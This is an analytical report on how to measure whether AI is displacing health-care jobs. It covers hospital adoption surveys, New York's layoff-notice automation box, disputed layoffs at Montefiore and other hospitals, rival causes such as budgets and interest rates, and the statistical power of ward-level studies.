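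Sectors that used more AI tended to lose jobs in early 2026, while those that used less gained them, according to an analysis by the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which analyses data for American insurers, reported in Risk & Insurance's *AI Adoption Shows Early Negative Correlation With Job Growth* (2026). Health care and social assistance was an exception, with relatively high use and solid job growth. The council attributes this growth to the variety of tasks in care jobs. That is plausible, but an ageing population would also produce the growth, and a comparison of a dozen or so sectors can't separate the two explanations.

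### Why hospitals report much higher rates

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals that the American Hospital Association surveyed between April and October 2025. They found that 81% used some form of AI. Use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals.

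Some of the uses are closer to office jobs than to clinical ones:

| Use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the patient's record | 45% |
| Summarising records for nursing handover | 33% |
| Writing prior authorisation requests to insurers | 30% |

Most of the gap between 81% and 8.3% comes from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau gives every business equal weight, so a dentist with two assistants counts as much as a hospital chain. If 90 care employers had five workers each and another ten had 500 each, and all ten large employers and nine of the small ones used AI, then 19% of employers would use it, but they would employ 93% of the workers. Across the whole economy, Bonney and colleagues find that 18% of firms use AI, and weighting firms by employment raises this to 32%. The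 Bureau doesn't publish a rate for hospitals, for confidentiality reasons, so its breakdown of health care omits the group with the most staff per employer.

Survey results also depend on who answers. The hospital association asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. In *Healthcare Providers’ Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption*, a survey of about 100 American health care workers, only 23.2% said their organisation had officially adopted AI, but 38.4% said it had trained staff in AI. Either some employers train staff in tools they haven't adopted, or some respondents didn't know what their employer had adopted. The second explanation is plausible, because a quarter of those who answered a question about who was leading adoption said they didn't know.

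### What "uses AI" leaves out

A hospital counts as a user whether one clinic is testing an AI scribe or every doctor uses one. In the five-centre study of AI scribes, only about a third of the clinicians who received one used it in at least half of their visits. The 73% figure for hospitals with scribes is therefore a poor guide to how many notes software drafts, and a poorer one to how many hours staff work.

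Surveys also miss software that workers don't think of themselves as using. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, collected nurses' accounts of AI through focus groups and combined them into a fictional nurse called Susan. In one night shift, Susan encounters at least eight kinds of AI, including a scheduling system that decides how many nurses work and a discharge program that talks to patients through a screen. A real nurse asked whether she uses AI might mention a charting tool and forget the scheduling system, though the scheduling system has more influence on how many nurses the ward employs.

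The institute campaigns against the rapid spread of AI in hospitals. Focus groups are useful for finding out what a survey should ask, but they can't show how common an experience is. Survey questions about specific functions, such as who sets the roster and who reads the heart monitors, would reveal more than a single question about AI.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected tasks and jobs. About 117,000 answered, around 10% of those it contacted. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording of the questions and the national results. Among businesses that used AI, 10.1% said it had replaced a task previously done by an employee, and 16.1% said it had replaced software or equipment. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the businesses that replaced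 employee tasks replaced only a small number of them.

Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of firms use AI only to augment tasks. This figure appears to cover only businesses that reported some effect, because in the North Carolina analysis, 51.5% of AI-using businesses nationally chose "none of the above" when asked what AI had done to tasks. If so, about a third of all AI-using businesses use it only to augment tasks.

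*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment. If 18% of the 117,000 respondents used AI and 2% of those cut jobs because of it, about 420 businesses in the sample did so. That is too few to say much about nursing homes or home care agencies. The question also covers total employment over six months, so an employer that left two posts unfilled might well answer "no change".

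Firms that used AI in more business functions, and changed their operations more to fit it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for this, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no clear difference. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a hospital's use of AI in billing, scheduling and insurance requests at once is a better indicator than nurses' use of a chatbot. Hospitals that used AI averaged 9.4 of the 16 uses on the hospital association's list, so a count of the administrative uses would be easy to produce each year.

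### New York's empty box

Businesses answer the Census Bureau in confidence, but their layoff notices in New York are public. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to warn workers and the state before large job cuts. In March 2025 the state's labour department added a box to the form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

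The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that by May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. The companies gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation.

This result limits the product of two unknowns: the share of layoffs in which automation played a part, and the share of the employers concerned who would admit it. If that product were more than about 1.9%, there would be at least a 95% chance of one or more ticks among 160 companies. So if automation contributed to 10% of these layoffs, probably fewer than one in five of the employers concerned were willing to say so. If it contributed to only 1%, there would be a one-in-five chance of no ticks even if every employer answered honestly.

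Employers have several reasons to leave the automation box empty. The legislature never changed the Act to mention automation, so companies may think the question is optional. The National Law Review notes that the form doesn't define automation or make clear whether it has to be the only cause of the layoffs. Ticking the box also creates a public record that a union or journalist can quote, while leaving it empty has no consequences for the employer.

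The Act also does not cover small layoffs. It applies to employers with at least 50 full-time staff in New York. A layoff counts if it affects at least 250 workers, or at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third or more of the staff at their site. Closing a site, or a whole operating unit within one, counts if at least 25 full-time workers lose their jobs. A hospital with 3,000 full-time staff could therefore cut 200 office jobs across its departments without filing a notice.

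Two bills before the state legislature would require employers to report more. One would require companies that are publicly traded or have more than 100 employees to report each year how AI affected their hiring and layoffs, and which positions they left unfilled. The data on unfilled positions would be the most valuable, because layoff notices don't include them. The other bill would require employers with 50 or more full-time staff to give notice when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of job losses or large cuts in hours. Employers would have to describe the tasks involved and name the vendor, and could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations.

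### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

The best-documented dispute over AI and care jobs in New York concerns 12 registered nurses in the utilization review department at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx. They read patients' records and argued to insurers that treatment was medically necessary, so that the hospital would get paid. The dispute involved too few jobs for the state's layoff notice form.

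The nurses had just taken part in the New York strike of early 2026, which lasted 41 days at Montefiore. Sarah Hughes (2026) reports in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses* that their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), won a contract clause on AI. If "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, the hospital must meet with the union to try to avoid it.

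When the nurses returned from their strike in February, managers had them start using a tool from Datavant, a health data company, to send patient information to insurers. The nurses thought it was meant to clear the strike backlog, but they had to keep using it after case numbers returned to normal, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026). On 6 May a union representative told them that the hospital planned to eliminate their positions. The hospital sent them letters on 28 May giving 45 days' notice, until 12 July. The WARN Act requires 90 days' notice, but only for cuts of at least 25 jobs, and the hospital was cutting 12.

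NYSNA says software replaced the nurses. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 nurses, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support nurses. Under her proposal, AI would have augmented the nurses' work instead of substituting for it.

Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading", according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). A spokesperson described the tool as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, said managers had told staff that Datavant was not AI. Managers had also said that someone would select the relevant parts of each patient's chart to send to the insurer, but the nurses weren't sure whether that would be a nurse or a machine. Truthdig notes that Datavant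 calls its product an AI platform on its website.

The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because the hospital had not met with the union before giving notice. Hughes reports that Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) describes a second grievance, in which the nurses suspect that managers are now doing work the contract reserves for union members. Both grievances appeared unresolved in early December 2026.

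The second grievance complicates the union's case. If managers are doing the reviews, the hospital has moved the work to people outside the union. If Datavant's employees are doing them, the hospital has outsourced the work. It is AI substitution only if software is doing the reviews or if each case now takes people much less time. More than one of these could be true. Dividing the total hours spent on insurance reviews, including those of managers and contractors, by the number of cases would settle most of the question.

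Fourth, part of the work may have stopped. The nurses say that complicated cases need judgment, and the hospital says the new tool handles paperwork. If nobody now argues the difficult cases, insurers will probably refuse more of Montefiore's claims, which would show in the hospital's billing records.

Whatever caused the job losses, the tool arrived about three months before the nurses heard of the plan and about five months before their jobs ended. This change in the software that a whole department had to use was an earlier warning than anything in vacancy or payroll data. It was a weak warning at the time, because a strike backlog was also a good explanation for the change.

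### Heart monitors in Ohio and claims in Utah

Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert nurses to emergencies. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, describes their replacement as AI, but the hospital's quoted statements refer instead to upgraded monitoring technology that sends patient data directly to bedside staff. A union representative said the union was meeting administrators to work out what would happen to the technicians.

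Nobody seems to dispute that technology is taking over the technicians' role. How much human work disappears is less clear, because nurses may have to respond to alerts that technicians used to filter. If one technician watches 40 patients around the clock, each patient accounts for 36 minutes of technician time a day. If the new system adds 12 minutes a day per patient to nurses' work, a third of the saving is lost. If it adds 36, there is no saving in hours, and the work has moved to people who cost more. (These numbers are invented.)

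This case would barely show up in staffing ratios, which usually leave out technicians who cover several wards. Local news coverage gave an earlier and clearer signal, but no precise count of jobs.

When Revere Health in Utah announced 177 layoffs in September 2025, it volunteered that the reason was a partner that automates claims processing. Axios contrasts these with 247 layoffs at Alameda Health System in California, which blamed expected cuts to Medicaid. Revere's statement makes automation the most likely cause, but some of the 177 jobs may have moved to the partner, if it employs people to handle claims its software can't.

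| | Montefiore | Mercy Health, Springfield | Revere Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Insurance reviews by nurses | Heart monitoring by technicians | Claims processing |
| Jobs | 12 | Dozens | 177 |
| Made public | July 2026 | November 2026 | September 2025 |
| Employer's explanation | Denies the union's account | Upgraded monitoring technology | Partner that automates claims |
| Is the technology AI? | Disputed | Press says so, hospital's statements don't | Probably at least in part |
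| Who does the work now? | Disputed | Bedside nurses, with new equipment | Partner company and its software |

### Similar layoffs with other explanations

These three cases look different from other layoffs in American health care. Conifer, which handles billing for hospitals, said in September 2026 that it would lay off more than 1,000 workers, months after the hospital chain CommonSpirit said it was ending its contract with Conifer early (Wicklund, 2026, *Conifer to lay off over 1,000 workers*). In the same month, Trinity Health, a nonprofit hospital system, announced 557 IT layoffs, citing financial pressure and a decision to outsource some technology roles (Jill Hughes, 2026, *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers*).

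In June, the Pittsburgh health system UPMC said it would lay off 200 people, mainly in non-clinical roles or roles dealing with its health plan members. It also cut 300 open positions (Halleman, 2026, *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions*). A count of layoffs would miss those 300 positions, which made up more than half of the jobs UPMC removed.

Together, the three announcements cover more than 1,750 layoffs, about nine times the total at Montefiore and Revere. Many of the jobs are of a kind that ranks high on AI exposure scores. If the employers' explanations are right, most of the cuts to hospital office staff had causes other than software.

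Those explanations might be incomplete. A hospital chain that takes billing back from a contractor may do the work with fewer people because it has better software. Knowing whether that happened here would require CommonSpirit's billing staff numbers from before and after the change.

### How far to believe each side

Employers' incentive to over-credit AI, which Brookings described, may be fairly new. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure, whereas soon after ChatGPT's release they may have had reason to hide it. He cites a study in which executives expected AI to bring larger productivity gains and lower employment than workers did.

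Montefiore has the opposite incentive, because admitting that AI caused the cuts would strengthen the union's claim that the hospital broke its contract. Contract clauses like this one protect workers, but they also make employers less likely to tell the truth about AI, so public evidence will get worse as more unions win them. The union, NYSNA, has an incentive to blame AI, because a story about machines replacing nurses attracts more support than one about outsourced paperwork.

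Software companies describe their products to attract buyers, so a vendor may call a tool an AI platform on its website while the hospital calls the same tool a paperwork program in its statement. Readers can't tell from either description how much of the review the tool does.

A statement is informative only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. Montefiore would probably deny replacing nurses with AI whether or not it had done so, so its denial is very weak evidence. The same goes for NYSNA's accusation. An admission from a hospital with an AI clause in its contract, or a union's concession that software had not taken its members' jobs, would be much stronger evidence. An arbitrator's ruling would be better still, because both sides would have to produce documents.

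The strongest case of substitution so far is the University of Wisconsin's replacement of remote human scribes. The evidence came from the university's own researchers, not from a layoff notice or a newspaper. They presented the number of clinicians using each kind of scribe and the money saved. Researchers may find more confirmed cases in hospitals' presentations about successful projects than in their press releases about job cuts.

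### What a register of cases should record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Montefiore, *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI*, states that the hospital replaced the nurses with AI-powered software, although that claim is disputed. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the reasoning behind its classification. The reasoning mentions the hospital's denial but then treats the replacement as established, so a count of such entries would be a count of accusations rather than confirmed replacements.

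A better register would separate the facts that both sides accept from each side's explanation. At Montefiore, both sides appear to accept that 12 posts were cut, that the hospital has a contract with Datavant, and that the nurses used Datavant's tool from February. The explanations would go in separate fields, with dates and sources, so that the classification could change after a later ruling without erasing the original record.

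Each entry also needs details that news reports often omit:

- the job title, the number of posts and the hours they covered, with deleted vacancies counted separately from dismissals
- the dates on which the employer bought the tool, staff began using it, workers received notice and the jobs ended
- the task the tool does, and who does the remaining parts, including managers and contractors
- the volume of work before and after, such as claims sent or patients monitored
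- other causes the employer faced at the time, such as a lost contract or a funding cut
- what happened a year later, including any ruling, rehiring or return to the old system

Researchers could use the dates to measure lead times, which are now mostly guesswork. The follow-up would show which employers announced a replacement and then abandoned it. Without follow-up, the register would only grow, because layoffs make the news more easily than quiet rehiring.

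The register should have one entry per case, however many articles cover it. The Montefiore story appeared in local papers, labour magazines and technology sites over five months, so a count of articles would reflect how angry the nurses were or how much press attention they drew. The register should also include comparable layoffs with no known link to AI, such as Conifer's. Without them, nobody could tell what share of cuts to hospital billing staff involve automation, or whether that share is rising.

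Even a careful register would miss most cases outside unions and big cities. A home care agency that replaces its only rota planner with software will probably never make the news. Comparing two independent lists can help estimate the number missing. If a register of news reports had 40 cases, a survey of employers found 30, and ten were on both lists, the register would have caught a third of the survey's cases, so its 40 cases would imply a total of about 120. The true total would probably be higher, because large layoffs are more likely to appear on both lists, which means the lists would not be fully independent. New York's form could have served as the second list, but with no boxes ticked, it provides no cases to match.

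## Separating AI from budgets, migration and demand

A layoff notice or a union complaint gives one party's reason for one decision. To find out whether AI is reducing care work more widely, researchers have to separate its effect from those of other changes in 2025 and 2026, several of which reduced hiring in the same kinds of jobs.

### Money, migration and age

American health care employers added an average of 34,000 jobs a month in 2025, down from 56,000 in 2024, Axios reported. Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford, told Axios that hiring had returned to its slower pre-pandemic pattern after a surge in which patients came back and hospitals replaced burned-out staff. That could explain much of the 39% drop in monthly job gains without any effect from AI.

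Medicaid cuts gave employers another reason to hire less. Alameda Health System in California, which treats many patients who cannot pay, expects the cuts to cost it $100 million a year by 2030. It announced 247 layoffs around the end of 2025. The layoffs included clinicians, which office software would not explain. Their timing also shows that a budget cut can reduce jobs years before its full effect on income.

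Migration limits can reduce headcount by leaving posts empty that employers still want to fill. Axios suggests that deportations and fewer health workers arriving on visas could shrink the supply of staff, especially in home care. The UK closed its visa route to new care workers from abroad in July 2025. In the same year the NHS recruited more UK than overseas staff, reversing the pattern since 2021, according to a summary of the Institute for Government's *Public services performance tracker 2025* (2025).

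The NHS workforce in England went from rapid growth to decline in less than two years. Measured in full-time equivalents, it grew by 3.9% in the year to August 2024 and by 1.9% in the following year, according to NHS Providers. The Royal College of Nursing calculates that it grew by only 1,200 staff in the year to March 2026, the smallest rise in thirteen years. By June it was 0.3% smaller than a year earlier.

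Financial limits can explain most of that slowdown, and staff numbers would probably have stalled even if hospitals had bought no AI. The Institute for Government found that 32 of the 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local NHS services, were forecasting a deficit for 2025/26, up from 18 the year before. NHS organisations then made a record £11 billion of savings, which in some areas meant cutting services and staff, according to Healthcare Management's *Slower recruitment and hospital activity growth help slash NHS top-up*. Warner's *Is the era of annual NHS top-ups over?* (2026) notes that the NHS broadly kept to its budget for the first time in over a decade, partly because hospital activity grew more slowly.

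Fewer staff are also leaving, which reduces the need to hire. The Institute for Government reports record low leaver rates, excluding the pandemic. A trust with 5,000 staff and a 10% leaver rate has to hire 500 people a year to stay the same size. If the rate drops to 8%, it has to hire only 400, so its adverts fall by a fifth even though it wants as many staff as before.

Ageing raises demand for care, which can hide substitution. Official projections cited by the Royal College of Nursing show the number of people in England aged 75 and over rising by 1.1 million, or 19%, between 2026 and 2036, which is about 1.8% a year. If this age group accounted for 40% of the NHS's work (an invented share), its growth alone would raise the workload by 0.7% a year, equal to roughly 9,600 full-time staff. A workforce that stayed the same size would then be doing more work per person, which headcount alone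 would not show.

### Adverts that fell before ChatGPT

Rising interest rates are the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in adverts for AI-exposed jobs across the whole economy. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analysed 238 million American job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025. Adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

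Both researchers work for Google, which sells AI and benefits from a reassuring answer, but others have found the same timing. New York Fed economists used a different exposure measure, which Anthropic built partly from records of how people use its AI. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), they report that adverts for more exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear break after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped widening after 2023, whereas gradual displacement by AI should have kept widening it. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues studied 4.6 million adverts in Sweden, where the central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022. Adverts for highly exposed jobs fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and any further fall after ChatGPT's release was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

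The timing of the early fall is better established than whether interest rates caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in industries sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who produced the Stanford payroll study, reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Both sides cite a 2020 study of monetary policy, which found that rate changes hit workers in easily automated tasks hardest, but those are probably not the same tasks that a language model can do. Lodefalk and colleagues found no relationship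 in Sweden between AI exposure and sensitivity to rates.

A hiring freeze can also produce the age pattern that many people associate with AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, everyone gets a year older and no 22-year-olds join. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the other age groups stay the same size. An NHS trust that stopped recruiting nurses to save money would show the same loss of young workers.

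However, an employer-wide hiring freeze would affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and studies that compare jobs within the same employer still find a difference. Using this comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen by about 16% relative to others by October 2025, up from 13% in July. In Sweden, the gap for the same age group was 5.5% by the first half of 2025, almost entirely because employers hired fewer people. The decline that began in 2022 therefore had other causes, but AI may have added to it from 2024.

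Interest rates probably affect care less than other sectors because governments and insurers pay for most of the work, though higher rates may make recruitment easier by reducing hiring elsewhere. A chart's start date also matters, because a graph of adverts for hospital schedulers that began in November 2022 could make an older decline look like an effect of AI.

### The pattern each cause leaves

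Each possible cause should produce a different combination of changes in the measures that hospitals and statisticians already collect. The table shows the changes expected if only one cause is present.

| Cause | Staff time per task | Output per worker | Mix of adverts | Hours per patient | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Falls, only for the tool's tasks | Rises | Fewer for the jobs that did those tasks | Fall in those jobs | Falls later in those jobs |
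| Augmentation absorbed by demand | Falls, only for the tool's tasks | Rises | Steady | Fall, as the same staff treat more patients | Steady or rising |
| Budget cuts | Steady, or falls for all tasks as staff rush | Steady or rising | Fewer for most jobs, often office jobs first | Fall in most jobs | Falls |
| Labour shortage | Steady, or falls for all tasks as staff rush | Steady or rising | More for the scarce jobs, open for longer | Fall below the planned level | Falls or stays below the number of funded posts |
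| Offshoring | Steady, once the contractor's staff are counted | Rises at the employer only | Fewer at the employer, more at the contractor | Fall for office work at the employer, steady on wards | Falls at the employer, rises at the contractor |

Output per worker is the least useful indicator in the table, because it can rise under every cause listed. Falling headcount isn't much better, since it can result from any of the causes except absorbed augmentation.

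Time per task is the most useful measure for identifying the effect of AI. Only a tool should cut the time spent on the tasks it does without changing the time spent on others. A hospital that has lost funding may rush all its work, but it has no reason to speed up discharge letters and not medicine rounds. The measure has to include the time of everyone who works on the task, because otherwise moving work offshore would look the same as using software to do it.

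Time per task falls whether AI replaces staff or helps them handle more patients, but the mix of job adverts and, later, headcount can distinguish the two. If discharge letters take half as long and the hospital keeps advertising for the clerks who write them, it is using the saved time to handle more patients. If it stops advertising for those clerks but not for other roles, it probably needs fewer of them. Rising pay would point to a shortage instead, as it did for radiologists.

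These tests cannot show whether AI contributed to the NHS's recent loss of office and support staff until someone measures how long office tasks took before and after AI was introduced.

Real cases also mix the causes. Suppose a hospital loses funding and has to cut 50 posts, and its new software saves work equal to 30 posts. If the hospital would have cut 50 posts anyway, the software has reduced the harm to patients without causing any job losses. If the funding returned and the hospital refilled only 20 posts, the other 30 would then count as displacement. Whether employers refill posts when funding returns is good evidence of displacement, but it comes far too late to be a warning.

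### Comparing wards that adopt at different dates

Short of a randomised trial, the best way to isolate a tool's effect is to compare people who get it earlier with those who get it later, since large employers rarely give software to everyone at once. Aslim and colleagues did this for visits and billing when a hospital network gave doctors access to an AI scribe at different times. The same method would work for staffing.

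A researcher first records the date each ward received the tool and, preferably, who chose the dates and why. The dates are most useful if they depended on something unrelated to staffing, such as the order in which the IT department upgraded its servers. The researcher then aligns the wards by months before and after each one's start date, so that month zero is March for one ward and September for another.

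Each ward's change should be compared only with the change on wards still waiting for the tool, because a comparison with earlier adopters can hide the effect. Suppose a tool lowers hours per patient by 0.1 each month once it arrives, and some wards get it in January and others in July. By September, hours have fallen by 0.3 since June on both groups of wards, because the effect on the January wards is still growing. The difference between the groups is zero, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the tool did nothing. Aslim and colleagues use a method designed to avoid this error.

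The next check is whether trends matched before adoption. The difference between wards about to get the tool and wards that will wait should stay close to its starting level until month zero. Aslim and colleagues found no sign of different trends before doctors got access. New York Fed economists showed that adverts for AI-exposed jobs fail this test because the exposed occupations were already falling behind.

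Passing a test for differing trends is weaker evidence than failing one. A difference of 0.02 hours per patient per month would go undetected in most samples, but over a year it would add up to 0.24 hours, which is 3% of an eight-hour figure and as large as many plausible effects of an AI tool.

The last step is to repeat the analysis for staff whom the tool should not affect. Suppose a hospital introduces software for discharge paperwork on some wards, and ward clerks' hours then fall by 10% on those wards and by 2% on the others, a gap of eight percentage points. Cleaners' hours fall by 6% and 1%, a gap of five points. The software does no cleaning, so something else probably reduced hours on the wards that have it, and the best estimate of the software's effect on clerks is the remaining three points.

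Clerks are better compared with workers who face the same risk of budget cuts but whose jobs the tool doesn't affect, such as switchboard operators. Cleaners are less suitable because a hospital short of money may protect them more or less than clerks. Repeating the Swedish study in health care would raise the same problem. Lodefalk and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same employer, which controls for a freeze that applies to everyone but not for a decision to protect nurses and cut office staff. In the NHS, clinical staff grew by 1.9% while other staff shrank by about 2.9%, so this comparison would show a gap of nearly five percentage points even if no trust had used AI.

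### When the comparison breaks down

Volunteers can distort this comparison, as they can in the scribe studies. Aslim and colleagues avoid some of this distortion by measuring the effect of getting access, whether or not a doctor used the scribe. Comparisons between hospitals are harder to protect from bias. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) reports higher AI adoption in larger hospitals and in metropolitan areas, and those hospitals may also find it easier to recruit.

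Managers often buy software as part of a wider reorganisation. If a ward gets an AI charting tool and a new shift pattern on the same day, comparing it with other wards measures their combined effect. Records of how much staff use the tool can help separate the effects. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, primary care doctors drafted 80 to 100 notes a month with the AI scribe in the later months, about four times as many as other doctors. If the scribe rather than a new booking system raised the number of visits, the rise should be larger in primary care.

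People who know a change is coming can act before it happens. The network did not tell doctors exactly when they would get access, which was a sensible precaution for a study of doctors' output. That precaution would not be enough for a study of jobs, because the managers who decide on staffing usually know the date and may stop recruiting months before.

Staff also move between wards. Suppose a tool frees 0.2 hours per patient on one ward, and the hospital moves those hours to a ward of the same size without the tool. Hours fall by 0.2 on the first ward and rise by 0.2 on the second, so comparing the two wards shows a cut of 0.4, although the hospital has cut nothing. The opposite error occurs if the hospital freezes recruitment everywhere because it expects savings. Hours then fall on both wards, and comparing them shows no effect. Comparing whole hospitals avoids both errors but leaves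 far fewer units to compare.

Finally, a staggered rollout needs some wards that are still waiting for the AI tool. If a hospital finishes its rollout in a year, no wards are left to compare with after that. Changes in headcount often take longer than a year, because most employers shrink by not replacing leavers. A staggered rollout is therefore better suited to measuring time per task, output and job adverts than the final loss of jobs, which it measures poorly.

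### How small a change a study can detect

A good design can still be too small. The calculation below is illustrative, but its inputs are reasonable for hospital wards. Patients receive an average of 8 hours of care per day, wards differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and a ward's figures before and after have a correlation of 0.8. The study has 50 wards with the tool and 50 without, and the smallest change it can reliably detect is:

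2.8 × √(4 × (1 − 0.8) × 1² / 50) = 0.35 hours, or 4.4%

Comparing each ward with its own past removes most of the lasting differences between wards. The variance of a ward's change is then 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4. Subtracting one group's average change from the other's doubles this to 0.8, and averaging over 50 wards in each group divides it by 50. The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

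With 200 wards in each group, the smallest detectable change is about 0.18 hours, or 2.2%. Halving it would take either four times as many wards or a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.8. Raising the correlation may be cheaper, because averaging several months of data and adjusting for how ill the patients are both make a ward's figures steadier.

The effects of current tools are probably near or below these limits. Nurses spend about 9% to 35.3% of their time on records, depending on the study. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026), a survey of 2,240 American nurses by a recruitment company, found that almost half of those using AI saved little or no time. More than an hour a day was saved by 24% of nurses whose employers had given them thoughtful training and 16% of those without it. If those nurses saved exactly one hour of a 12-hour shift and everyone else saved nothing,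 the average saving would be 2.0% of the shift with that training and 1.3% without it.

| Assumption | Cut in hours per patient day | Wards needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Tool halves a 35.3% share of time, all of it cut | 1.4 hours (18%) | A handful |
| Tool halves a 9% share, all of it cut | 0.36 hours (4.5%) | About 50 |
| Tool halves a 9% share, a third of it cut | 0.12 hours (1.5%) | About 440 |
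| Savings as nurses report them, all cut | 0.11 to 0.16 hours (1.3% to 2.0%) | About 250 to 550 |

Even the last two rows are generous, because they apply nurses' time savings to assistants, who do less charting. Nurses may also have overestimated their savings, since doctors' estimates of their own time savings were often unrelated to those recorded in the logs.

A study with 50 wards in each group could easily miss a 3% cut, so finding no change does not show that there was none. NHS Providers counted 367,510 nurses and health visitors in August 2025, and 3% of that is about 11,000 posts. Effects are even harder to detect when they run in opposite directions. Order-entry software led some nursing homes to cut nurses and others to hire them, and a study would have to split its sample to see this. With 25 wards of each type in each group, the smallest detectable change rises to half an hour,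 or 6.3%.

The number of wards can also overstate how much information a study has. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest detectable effect depends on the number of effectively independent groups, however many observations each contains. In its European data, most of the signal came from two or three countries, and the smallest detectable effect was up to 4.5 times the estimated effect. The same problem arises when all the wards in a hospital adopt a tool together, because they share a budget. With ten wards per hospital and a correlation of 0.3 between their changes, 200 wards provide only as much information as 54 independent ones, and the smallest detectable change rises back to about 4.3%.

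National surveys can also miss small effects. Dominski and colleagues estimate that employment of all workers fell by 0.6% for each standard deviation of AI exposure between 2023 and mid-2026. The standard error was 1.35 points, so their survey could reliably detect only falls of about 3.8% or more, and they acknowledge that it may miss a modest decline. Denmark's linked records allow much more precise estimates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study there that could rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than about 1%.

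### Proposals for better data

Lodefalk and colleagues want frequent data from individual employers on whom they hire, by age, occupation and exposure to new technology. Sweden can already produce most of this. Employers there send the tax authority a monthly list of everyone on their payroll, and researchers can link it to each worker's age, sex and occupation to see who joins and who leaves. Lodefalk and colleagues know of no comparable register in the United States, where researchers rely on private payroll and CV data.

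Other countries would need to collect their own records, because results from one country may not apply in another. Finnish researchers using a similar design found no comparable loss of young workers in exposed jobs. The decline in Sweden barely changed when Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of jobs and used the Finnish exposure measure.

Even the Swedish register doesn't record which employers use AI, so researchers have to infer it from occupations. Linking software licences to payroll records would provide that information. Aslim and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by linking the scribe company's usage logs to the hospital network's records. To study staffing, the licence data would need to include only the tool, the site, the go-live date and the number of users. England is well placed to try this because the NHS draws its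 workforce statistics from a single HR and payroll system. The workforce plan, which PoliticsHome expects in the new year, could require trusts to report licence dates as they already report vacancies.

New job codes would distinguish occupations that official statistics merge, such as medical scribes and transcriptionists. Updating the tasks recorded for an existing job is already routine. Lund and colleagues note that the US government has re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates to its occupational database since 2023. Adding an occupation is more disruptive, because the old series ends and the new one has no history. Statisticians could code the same workers both ways for a year, which costs more but makes the two series comparable.

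Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend tracking pay and job adverts alongside employment, as well as how tasks change within each level of seniority. Bertamini and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a ratio to also publish the two numbers behind it. The ratio of AI-exposed to clinical job adverts halves if adverts for coders halve or if adverts for nurses double, but only the first could be a sign of displacement. A researcher with both counts can tell which happened, but not what caused it.

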